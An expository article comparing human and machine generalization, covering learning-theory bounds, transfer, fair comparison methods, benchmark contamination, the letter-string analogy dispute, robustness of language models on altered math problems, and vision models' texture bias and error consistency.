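# Human and machine generalization: where learned AI systems fail to carry knowledge into new situations

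## What generalization means for people and for machines

People and machines generalize when they apply what they have learned from some cases to new ones. A child who has seen five dogs can recognize a sixth, and a spam filter trained on a million labelled messages can sort the next one. Psychologists have studied this ability for more than a century. It is also the usual measure of success in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs from data.

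Cognitive science and machine learning have repeatedly borrowed from each other. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) recounts that early experiments on how people form concepts inspired the first algorithms for learning decision trees, and that cognitive scientists proposed multilayer neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems. Researchers disagree about whether these systems generalize the way people do. Both people and machines make mistakes on unfamiliar cases, but the mistakes often differ.

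### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each of a thousand labels.

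Training starts from arbitrary weights. The training program runs an example through the network and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the output is from the right answer. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps, the network usually does well on the training examples. The training distribution is the range of cases those examples come from and how often each kind of case occurs.

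A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the network to reduce its loss on a very large body of text. The loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that followed. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies, or adjusts the network to favor replies that human raters preferred.

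In-context learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, does not change the model's weights. For example, if a prompt lists three invented words with their plurals, the model can often supply the plural of a fourth. Ilievski and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is only a proxy for what developers want, since no simple formula captures human intentions. They add that researchers only partly understand the generalization that emerges from training on this proxy.

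A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers commonly let the model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and reinforce the steps that led to correct results. Each written step becomes input for the next, so the model can use more computation on harder questions and correct earlier mistakes. Its score is therefore a different kind of evidence from that of a model that has to answer at once, much as a person's worked answer differs from a snap judgement.

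### Process, product and operator

Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three senses of "generalization." The process is constructing a general rule or concept from examples. The product is the resulting rule, concept or model. The operator is that product applied to new data.

Suppose someone who has never bought an avocado wants to know which ones are ripe. She brings home a dozen, presses each with her thumb, cuts it open, and settles on the rule that a ripe avocado gives slightly. Pressing and cutting is the process, the rule is the product, and she uses the rule as an operator when she presses a thirteenth avocado in the shop. A machine version would start from a table of firmness and colour readings with a label for each fruit. Training would be the process, the finished weights would be the product, and the machine would use those weights as an operator to make a prediction about a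 new fruit.

Two learners can give the same answer about the thirteenth avocado even if they reached it by different processes and formed different representations. Ilievski and colleagues think this is normal. In their view, people tend to form sparse concepts that they can recombine, while statistical systems learn patterns and probability distributions, and the two respond differently to cases far from the training data. The claim is sweeping, and the evidence for it has to come from particular models on particular tests.

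They distinguish abstraction, extension and analogy within the process, and credit French for the distinction. Abstraction forms a general schema from concrete instances by keeping only what they share, as the shopper did with her dozen avocados. Extension applies an existing schema to further situations, as when she starts pressing pears and mangoes. Analogy changes the schema to fit a new context. If she wants to know whether a cake is done, pressing still helps, but a finished cake springs back, whereas a ripe avocado gives way. She keeps the idea that a surface's response to touch reveals the state inside, but has to change how she reads the response.

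Each of these has rough counterparts in machine learning. Abstraction corresponds to classification or regression, extension to learning from a few examples or to continual learning, and analogy to transfer learning, in which developers reuse what a network learned on one task for another. The match between analogy and transfer learning seems loose, since old weights can improve a network's performance on a new task without anything like the mapping from avocado to cake.

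The same framework describes two kinds of error. A learner undergeneralizes when a change that should not matter alters its answer, as when a vision system loses accuracy because the camera changed. It overgeneralizes when it ignores a difference that matters. The shopper would overgeneralize if she applied her rule to the apples and picked the soft ones. Ilievski and colleagues count language models' false but fluent statements ("hallucinations") as overgeneralization, and note that people also overgeneralize when they stereotype.

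### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory studies how far success on the training examples predicts success on new ones. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates the difficulty with a coach who lets every archer shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. If the group contains many poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky and be chosen. The archers stand for candidate rules, the trial shots for predictions on the training data, and the competition for a new case. The winning rule's training score therefore tends to overstate its quality, and more so when there are many candidates and little data.

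For a finite set of candidates the size of this effect has a simple limit. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of $|\mathcal{H}|$ yes-or-no rules and $N$ the number of training examples. Write $\operatorname{err}_S(h)$ for the share of training examples that rule $h$ gets wrong, and $\operatorname{err}_D(h)$ for its probability of error on a fresh case from the distribution $D$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the following bound, which holds for all the rules at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

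$$|\operatorname{err}_D(h)-\operatorname{err}_S(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that the two error rates of one fixed rule differ by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. Summing over all the rules gives a chance of at most $2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$ that any of them is off by that much. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the bound.

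With a thousand candidate rules and 95% confidence, 100 examples guarantee only that training error and true error are within 23 percentage points of each other. With 10,000 examples, the margin shrinks to 2.3 points, and increasing the number of rules to a million widens it only to 3.0 points.

This reasoning works less well for large networks. A network whose weights take up 32 bits each has so many possible settings that the bound is uninformative until there are about eleven training examples per weight, yet many networks have generalized well with far fewer. Ilievski and colleagues attribute this to intrinsic regularization, meaning that training itself favours some solutions over others. Theorists have sharper bounds, but the simple one is enough to show the assumption that matters here.

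The training examples are independent draws from $D$, and the error in question is on further draws from the same $D$. Hoeffding's inequality needs this because it concerns how close an average of independent draws comes to the mean of their distribution, and it gives no information about any other distribution.

Suppose the shopper's store sells only Hass avocados, whose skin darkens as they ripen, and that in its stock dark fruit is always soft and green fruit always hard. "Dark means ripe" and "soft means ripe" then fit her dozen equally well, and the bound covers both rules for the next Hass. If the store switches to Fuerte avocados, which stay green when ripe, the colour rule fails on every ripe fruit. The colour rule was a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases by using a feature other than the intended one, and a thousand more Hass avocados would not have exposed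 it. More generally, two rules can agree on everything the training distribution contains and disagree in any way outside it, and the training data then gives no basis for choosing between them.

Some bounds do reach across distributions, at a price. Work on domain adaptation, the problem of carrying a model from a source domain to a different target domain, limits the error of a rule $h$ on the target roughly as follows, leaving aside terms for sample size and the complexity of the rules:

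$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + d(S,T) + \min_{h'}\,[e_S(h')+e_T(h')]$$

Here $e_S$ and $e_T$ are the error rates on source and target, and $d$ measures the distance between the two domains. The last term is the combined error of the best single rule for both. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) explains that if this term is large, there is no guarantee that a rule from the source will work on the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says the term cannot be estimated. Computing it would require the right answers in the target domain. In the avocado case the term is close to zero, because softness works for both varieties. But the distance is large, because none of the Hass avocados were both green and soft, so the bound still gives the shopper little assurance.

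Ilievski and colleagues report that, in the general case, nothing guarantees that a system will perform well on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training distribution. They add that the established theory deals mainly with abstraction and offers much less on extension and analogy. A system may still succeed on unfamiliar cases, but someone has to test it to find out. People have no guarantee either, and their success in new situations must rest partly on knowledge they already have.

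### Near and far transfer

Psychologists have mostly studied how people handle unfamiliar cases as transfer, the use of knowledge from one task or setting to do better in another. Transfer is near when the two look alike and far when only their underlying structure matches. Pressing a Fuerte avocado after learning on Hass is near transfer, and pressing the cake is far transfer.

Researchers disputed for a hundred years how often people manage far transfer. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute the deadlock to researchers comparing "apples and oranges". They set out nine dimensions along which a transfer test can vary. Three concern the content: what kind of skill the person learned, what change in performance the test measures, and how much the person has to remember unaided. The other six describe how much the new context differs from the old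 one in knowledge domain, physical place, time, purpose, social setting and modality (for example, hearing something in a lecture versus writing it in an exam). In their view, a single figure for the size of far transfer makes no sense, because the evidence for transfer was substantial under some conditions and nobody had tested other important ones.

*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes a student who learns basic genetics in class and then, over winter break, talks with a relative about the odds that a baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge domain is nearly the same and only weeks have passed. But the student is in a different place, is having a conversation instead of taking an exam, and is discussing a family matter instead of doing coursework. So the transfer is near on some dimensions and far on others.

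Transfer can also fail at any of three steps, since the student has to recognize that the old knowledge is relevant, recall it correctly and apply it to the new case. Recognition is often the step that fails. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak in 1983, which the review describes, giving people the underlying principle or a diagram of it did not help them with a new problem, but giving them several examples with different surface details did. Similarity of topic is a poor guide to whether transfer will succeed. Students in one study applied knowledge about bat wings to aircraft design, while students in another failed to transfer knowledge from one concept to another in the same section of a textbook chapter.

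A claim that a machine "cannot transfer" needs the same care. Knowledge domain and modality have obvious equivalents for a program, but social setting may not. Developers of language models also often do not disclose the training data, so outsiders can only guess how far a test is from anything the model has processed.

### Performance, competence and fair comparison

A wrong answer may mean that a learner lacks the knowledge, or that something kept the learner from showing it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance in language to machines. Competence is the underlying knowledge, and performance is what the system does when prompted to use it. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet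 they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

The distinction can also confirm differences. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its syntax.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or, where neither works, giving each a task that suits it. His cases and some related work suggest that people and machines should get the same information, instructions and chance to practise, and that experimenters should report who the human participants were, how they took the test and how they scored. Failing to do any of these can create a gap between the human and machine results or hide one.

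Comparisons between people and machines can mislead when the two receive different information. An image network receives exact pixel values, whereas a person sees the picture through a screen and an eye. This difference may help explain why tiny changes to the pixels of a cat photograph can make a network answer "dog" while people notice nothing, a result some researchers took as proof that networks process images in an alien way. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. Those changes added features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to answer "dog". Firestone notes that unequal information need not explain every such case. It can also favour the machine. Some game-playing programs have beaten expert players while having a constant view of the whole map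 and superhuman reaction times, and these advantages may conceal weaker strategy. A language model's information also depends on its harness, the software around the model that feeds it observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions.

The answers a test allows are part of its instructions. Image networks, which must choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently label certain noise patterns "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a few labels from that list, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Part of the gap between people and networks had therefore come from the answer format. The format can also hide a gap, because a person who picks "crossword puzzle" as the best available label may see only grey bars.

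Training affects which features a network relies on, and the standard example is texture. People shown a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant call it a cat, while many image networks classify it as an elephant. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer identified the object, the networks switched to shape. They could have used shape before, but their earlier training had never required it.

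Training data is contaminated when it contains test items or close copies of them. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks from before its release and much worse on later ones, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from memorization. Giving learners equal amounts of practice does not fully make their scores comparable, at least for people, because the way practice is arranged also matters. In a study of 54 school classes that *Transfer* reports, pupils who practised mixed types of mathematics problem scored 61% on a surprise test a month later, against 38% for those who practised one type at a time.

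The human baseline for judging machines can be too high or too low. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence, which creates gaps that would disappear in a comparison with real people. A baseline that is too low can hide real gaps. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, discusses a 2023 comparison in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers to medical questions good or very good, against 22% of physicians' answers. The physicians' answers were posts on a Reddit forum, so the result is weak evidence about what the same doctors would say in a consultation. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that claims about an algorithm's success depend on measuring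 people just as rigorously on the same task.

However, testing people and networks under identical conditions is not always fair. People can name an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy had declined only gradually on the same patches, so researchers inferred a fundamental difference. But those patches came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues instead selected patches by how informative they were to the networks, the networks' accuracy fell just as sharply.

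One gap between people and machines that survived such scrutiny is in judging whether two things are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone considers whether the comparison was unfair to the networks. He finds that sharper human eyesight does not explain the result, that people and networks chose between the same two answers, and that the task does not seem to be tailored to people, since ducklings and pigeons manage similar ones. He concludes that the difference is probably deep, but only for these networks, which date from 2018, and notes that a different architecture might remove it.

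## When a situation counts as new

Kim and colleagues trained their nine networks themselves, so they knew every picture the networks had processed before the test. Outsiders usually lack that knowledge about a large language model, and they need it because whether something is new depends on what the learner has already seen. A chess opening can be new to one player and routine for her opponent. A test question is new to a model only if the training data contained neither the question nor anything close enough to supply the answer.

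### Kinds of novelty

A primary school pupil is given this problem: "Sam buys 3 pens at 2 dollars each and pays with a 10-dollar note. How much change does he get?" The answer is 4 dollars. A teacher who wants to know whether the pupil has learned the method, and not just this answer, can change the problem in at least five ways.

| What is new | The changed problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Sam hands over a 10-dollar note for 3 pens that cost 2 dollars apiece. What does he get back? | 4 |
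| Values | Sam buys 7 pens at 4 dollars each and pays with a 50-dollar note. | 22 |
| Combination | The pens are half price, and the pupil has met discounts and change only in separate problems. | 7 |
| Rule | All the numbers are in base 9, where "10" means nine. | 3 |
| Domain | A tank holds 10 litres, and each of 3 trips uses 2 litres. How much is left? | 4 |

A changed problem is a weak test if its answer stays the same, because a pupil who had memorized "4" would still pass with the new wording and in the new domain. The five kinds have no fixed order of difficulty. Base 9 is routine for someone who has practised it, and a new domain may not be hard for a pupil who sees that fuel runs down the way money does.

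### Contamination and three ways round it

Contamination can happen unintentionally, because developers collect training text from the web, which contains many benchmark questions with worked answers. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023), a commentary on a well-known claim about machine reasoning, argues that even someone with access to the training data would find it nearly impossible to confirm that it contains no test items or material derived from them.

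Showing that an item was in a model's training data is easier than showing that it was absent. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave nine language models the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles and asked for the rest word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which is hard to explain except by memory. Failure on this test is weaker evidence that a riddle was new to a model, since the model might have learned the answer without the exact wording.

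One way round contamination is to alter a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced counterfactual tasks, which are ordinary tasks with one of the usual assumptions changed, such as arithmetic in base 9. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on the altered task as on the standard one, whereas a model whose procedure fits only the usual conditions should do worse. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly scored above chance on the altered tasks, so they had learned something that carried over. But they did worse than on the standard versions, and Wu and colleagues concluded that part of their success depended on the usual conditions.

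However, a model may score lower on an altered task for other reasons. The change may make the task harder for anyone, or the model may not have understood what changed. Researchers therefore add comprehension checks, which ask directly about the new rule, and give the altered task to people as well. They have altered tasks outside arithmetic too, such as the stories psychologists use to test whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs.

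Test-makers can also keep their items private. If none has leaked, a model cannot get a good score by recalling those exact items, but it may still get one because it learned from very similar public items. Readers cannot check private items for mistakes or shortcuts, so they have to trust that the test is good. Each time someone runs the test on a developer's servers, the items also leave the test-maker's control.

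The remaining option is to write the test after the model's training has ended. If the developer's stated cutoff date is right, the training data can't contain the exact questions, but a new question may still follow a familiar pattern. Once the test's makers publish it, the next model's training data may also include the test.

### The letter-string dispute

The longest argument over altered tasks is about letter puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter devised to study how people draw analogies. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter has moved one step along the alphabet. "i j k e" is also defensible, by the rule "replace the last letter with e". Test-makers therefore count an answer as "correct" if it follows the rule they had in mind, which is usually the one people prefer.

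Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave analogy puzzles to 57 UCLA students and to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023) that GPT-3 did better overall. They argued that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without training for the task.

Hodel and West replied that puzzles in the ordinary alphabet may well have been in the training data, so they shuffled the alphabet to make the puzzles less familiar. Suppose the shuffled alphabet begins p, r, e, m, u, k. If "p r e m" becomes "p r e u", then "r e m u" should become "r e m k". The solver has to notice that u comes directly after m in this alphabet, infer that the last letter moves one step along, and find that k follows u. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet for the last step will answer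 "r e m v".

In their hardest condition, Hodel and West also widened the step from one letter to two, so that "p r e m" would become "p r e k". GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle. It still did well on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, in which the solver only deletes or rearranges letters already in the puzzle, without looking up a new one. By contrast, 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on the new puzzles as on the originals, although Webb had expected people to find the new ones much harder too.

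Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how unfamiliar the alphabet was. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested about 260 people online. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, and their scores stayed fairly steady from one alphabet to the next. GPT-3 averaged 49% and GPT-4 45%, and both did worse as the alphabets became less familiar. On the most complex puzzles, people averaged only 26% and GPT-4 20%, and neither score changed much with the alphabet. People were therefore clearly more robust than the models only on puzzles that people could solve.

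Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offer a different explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which language models do badly. GPT-4 correctly identified how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet only 11% of the time. By itself, it solved 22% of the puzzles. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and used the code only to look up each letter's position. When told not to use code, that version solved only 22.5%. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped, but not enough to match people.

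Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) also checked for contamination in the preprint of their reply, because Hodel and West had published their puzzles before the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version in the main experiment. The code-writing version did just as well on a second invented alphabet. An older GPT-4, whose training had ended before the puzzles appeared, did about as badly without code as the newer one did. The improvement therefore came from access to code rather than exposure to the puzzles.

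Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. A solver can see that u follows m in the invented alphabet without knowing that u is the fifth letter. The puzzle requires only applying the idea of "next" to an unfamiliar order, and Hofstadter meant the domain to exclude arithmetic on letters. In their comprehension checks, GPT-4 named the next letter in a shuffled alphabet every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time.

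These checks don't necessarily contradict GPT-4's 11% in the other experiment, because the questions differed. "What comes after m?" specifies which relation to use, but to answer "How far is u from m?" or solve the puzzle, the model has to find the relation itself. GPT-4 seems to have been able to apply "next" when asked, but not to spot it reliably when the question didn't mention it. Webb and colleagues treat finding the distance between letters as a side task that interferes with measuring analogy, while Lewis and Mitchell consider seeing how two letters relate to be part of the analogy itself. They disagree less about what GPT-4 did than about which parts of the task belong to the ability being tested.

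Another of Lewis and Mitchell's results is harder to attribute to counting. They used a puzzle from Webb and colleagues, a three-by-three grid of digits that follow a pattern, with one cell left blank. In the original, the blank is always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to other cells, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either GPT-4 or people, so not every unfamiliar feature lowered accuracy.

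In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) added a human group that is far from expert, 42 Dutch children aged seven to nine. Children, adults and models attempted the same simple puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of keyboard symbols. The table gives the percentage correct.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
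|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the models matched or beat the children in the familiar alphabet, but every model did worse than the children on the symbols. The children made many mistakes, but no more in a strange alphabet than in their own. Claude 3.5 could find next and previous letters about equally well in all three alphabets, so difficulty finding neighbouring letters does not explain its decline. However, Stevenson and colleagues capped each reply at 10 tokens, an important restriction that left the models no room to write out intermediate steps.

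Studies of the models' internal workings give mixed evidence. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) reports finding no single representation of "next" in Llama-3.1 70B that serves both ordinary and shuffled alphabets. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell, Webb and colleagues, 2025) identifies a three-stage mechanism for abstract reasoning in language models that works much like symbol manipulation. A model could have such a mechanism but lack a good representation of "next" for it to use.

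The dispute does settle the narrower point that GPT-4 with code cannot have solved the puzzles by recalling the answers, because they used an alphabet made up for the experiment. Webb and colleagues concede that people do not write code to count letters, but point out that people, too, often solve an unfamiliar problem by turning it into a familiar one. None of these studies tested a reasoning model.

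### What remains of the drop

Researchers have a longer record of testing models, including recent ones, on altered arithmetic word problems. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic from 100 problems in GSM8K, a widely used grade-school set. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes how they turned each problem into a template, so that a program can fill in new names and numbers and compute the new answer. Each template gives many test items, and researchers can measure how much a model's score varies between versions that need the same reasoning. Harder versions add one or two steps. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a GSM-Symbolic result in which adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

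Later models still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. *MathRobust-LV* (October 2025) reported this for every model it tested. But the size of the drop now depends heavily on the model. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* (August 2026) altered the same 100 problems again and tested three models. GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason step by step before answering, became much less accurate when the researchers added distracting material, while the reasoning model o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

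*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes of presentation to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper calls Claude's large drop an anomaly, and its cause is unclear. Two smaller models with openly available weights lost 47% and 53%, and one of those was a reasoning model. Training a model to reason step by step therefore does not guarantee robustness, and neither does a high score on the original problems.

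A small average drop in accuracy can also hide large drops on particular problems. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists one competition problem that GPT-5.2 always solved in its original form but only 60% of the time after rewording. On another, typing errors cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. The organizers chose these cases because they show failures, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

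The average loss for the two most robust models in these tests is in single figures, so nobody can assume a large drop in a current model without testing it. The 65% loss from 2024 and the 3% loss here are not directly comparable, because the problems and the alterations were different.

Altered versions of familiar puzzles are a harder test, because the solver may recall the well-known answer instead of working out the right one. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven leading models often repeated the reasoning for the well-known version of a logic puzzle after a small change had made that reasoning wrong. Fascendini and colleagues tested both people and models for the same failure with their 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and there is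 no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

The models solved 85% of the real riddles and 51% of the altered ones. A hundred adults, most of whom did not know the riddles, solved 51% of the real ones and 81% of the altered ones. The models' wrong answers to altered riddles usually assumed a trick that was not there. The memory test described earlier links this to training, because a model that could recite a riddle was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve the altered version.

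Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models failed to check whether the question had a trick, even if it was sensible to expect a trick because questions phrased like riddles nearly always have one. People saw the same mixture of questions and mostly did check, though they often missed the trick when there was one. But none of the nine models had its reasoning mode on, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. GPT-5.4's score fell very little on the altered AIME problems, so its failures here may reflect the need to answer quickly more than what it can do with time to work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped least, and it recognized most of the altered riddles for what they were.

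### Centaur and its missing instructions

In all these cases, researchers changed a task and measured how far the score fell. Centaur's score was a problem because it fell too little. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature* in July 2025 as a model of human behaviour. They fine-tuned a large language model on data from psychological experiments covering 160 tasks to predict participants' next choices. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants, including in tasks outside its fine-tuning data, and beat several models psychologists had built for particular tasks.

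The measure was negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, which is also the loss used in language-model training. Lower scores are better. If Centaur gives probability 0.8 to the option a person then picks, the score for that choice is 0.22 (using natural logarithms). Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69.

The Brighter Side of News reports that researchers at Zhejiang University then changed the information given to Centaur on four tasks. In the first condition, they removed the instructions but kept the description of what participants did. In the second, they also removed the description, leaving only the sequence of choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. They argued that a model that relied on the instructions should drop to chance without them and should always answer J in the third condition.

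Centaur did neither. It still beat the specialized psychological models on two of the four tasks when given only the sequence of choices, and on all four when the instructions were missing or false. It did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. The critics concluded that it relied largely on statistical patterns in the data, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

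The first two conditions are weaker evidence than they seem. People do repeat and alternate their choices, so a psychologist who had only the list of past choices could also use this pattern to predict the next one better than chance. This is a legitimate way to predict behaviour, and it counts as a shortcut only if the claim is that Centaur simulates how a person understands and carries out a task. The false instruction is stronger evidence, because anyone who followed it would answer J every time.

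The dispute also bears on what "unseen task" means. People may respond to a task that is absent from the fine-tuning data with the same habits they show in the tasks that were included. For a model that relies on those habits, such a task is hardly new. The instructions in the training data presumably always matched the choices, so a model that mostly ignored them would have lost little accuracy. To test whether Centaur uses the instructions or relies on habits, researchers could give people and Centaur new instructions that call for the opposite of the habitual response, and compare Centaur's predictions with what those people do.

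## Robustness: recognizing things under changed conditions

Unlike instructions that call for an unusual response, many new situations leave the right answer unchanged and alter only the conditions, such as the light or the quality of the picture. For example, a cat in fog is still a cat. A learner is robust if its accuracy holds up when irrelevant conditions change.

Robustness is the ability to apply a concept one already has under changed conditions, such as recognizing a familiar chair in a dim attic. It differs from abstraction, which forms the concept, as when someone looks at three chairs by one designer and tries to work out what they have in common. The two are connected because a concept built on the wrong feature may fail when the light changes.

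The task determines which conditions are irrelevant. Colour hardly matters for recognizing a banana, but it matters a lot for judging whether the banana is ripe. A drop in accuracy also means little without the starting accuracy, because a network that guesses at random does no worse on foggy images than on clear ones.

Vision is a convenient test case because experimenters can show people and networks the same images and change one property at a time. But people can look at a picture for longer than a simple network processes it. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review, describes experiments that limited this difference by showing people each image for 200 milliseconds, long enough for the eye to rest on it once. A high-contrast noise pattern followed immediately, to limit feedback from later stages of human visual processing to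 earlier ones. The human scores therefore reflect a single glance, and people might do better with more time. Naming an object is also a narrower task than solving a visual puzzle or following a social scene on video, which both require reasoning about what one has recognized.

### Noise and other distortions

Image noise can turn scattered pixels black or white, or shift the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images with one kind of noise. The networks then recognized images with that kind of noise better than people did, but failed on images with another kind.

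The networks had therefore beaten people only within their training distribution. A developer could also add the second kind of noise to the training images, but they would still lack the effects of fog, scratches and cheap cameras.

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues reported that the best models had caught up with people in accuracy on most of the distortions they tested. The models still made mistakes on different images than people did.

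### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy but fail on entirely different pictures. Error consistency measures how much their failures overlap, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracies alone.

Suppose a person and a network each name 90% of a set of images correctly. They agree on an image, in the sense that matters here, if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of the images and both wrong on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.82. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ in general it is

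$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

High accuracy thus produces high agreement by itself, so the raw figure says little about whether two observers work in a similar way. The measure $\kappa$ (kappa) subtracts the expected agreement from the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ and divides by the most that could remain:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

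If the person and the network agree on 86% of the images, $\kappa = (0.86-0.82)/(1-0.82) = 0.04/0.18$, or about 0.22. With 100 images, they each make ten errors and share three of them, when only one shared error would be expected by chance. $\kappa$ would be 1 if they failed on the same ten images and about −0.11 if they shared no errors.

The measure has limits. With only 100 images, two unrelated observers would share three or more errors about 6% of the time, so researchers need many more images to measure a small $\kappa$ well. Unequal accuracies also lower the highest possible $\kappa$. If one observer is right on 90% of the images and another on 70%, they can agree on at most 80%, which limits $\kappa$ to about 0.41. Finally, two observers who use quite different features may both fail on the blurriest images because those are hard for anyone, and this raises $\kappa$ even though the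 observers have little else in common.

A low $\kappa$ at equal accuracy is still good evidence that people and networks rely on different features. It also means that a person can catch more of a network's mistakes, because the two tend to fail on different images.

### Texture and shape

The best-studied difference in features is between texture and shape, as in the picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested people and convolutional networks on such pictures. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16, a standard network of the period. The 2023 review reports that the share of texture answers ranged from 57.1% to 82.8% across several architectures.

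In the same experiments, networks and people did equally well on greyscale photographs, but the networks did much worse on black silhouettes and worse still on drawings that showed only edges. This may be partly because the networks had never processed a drawing. The mixed pictures avoided this problem because their overall statistics resemble those of photographs.

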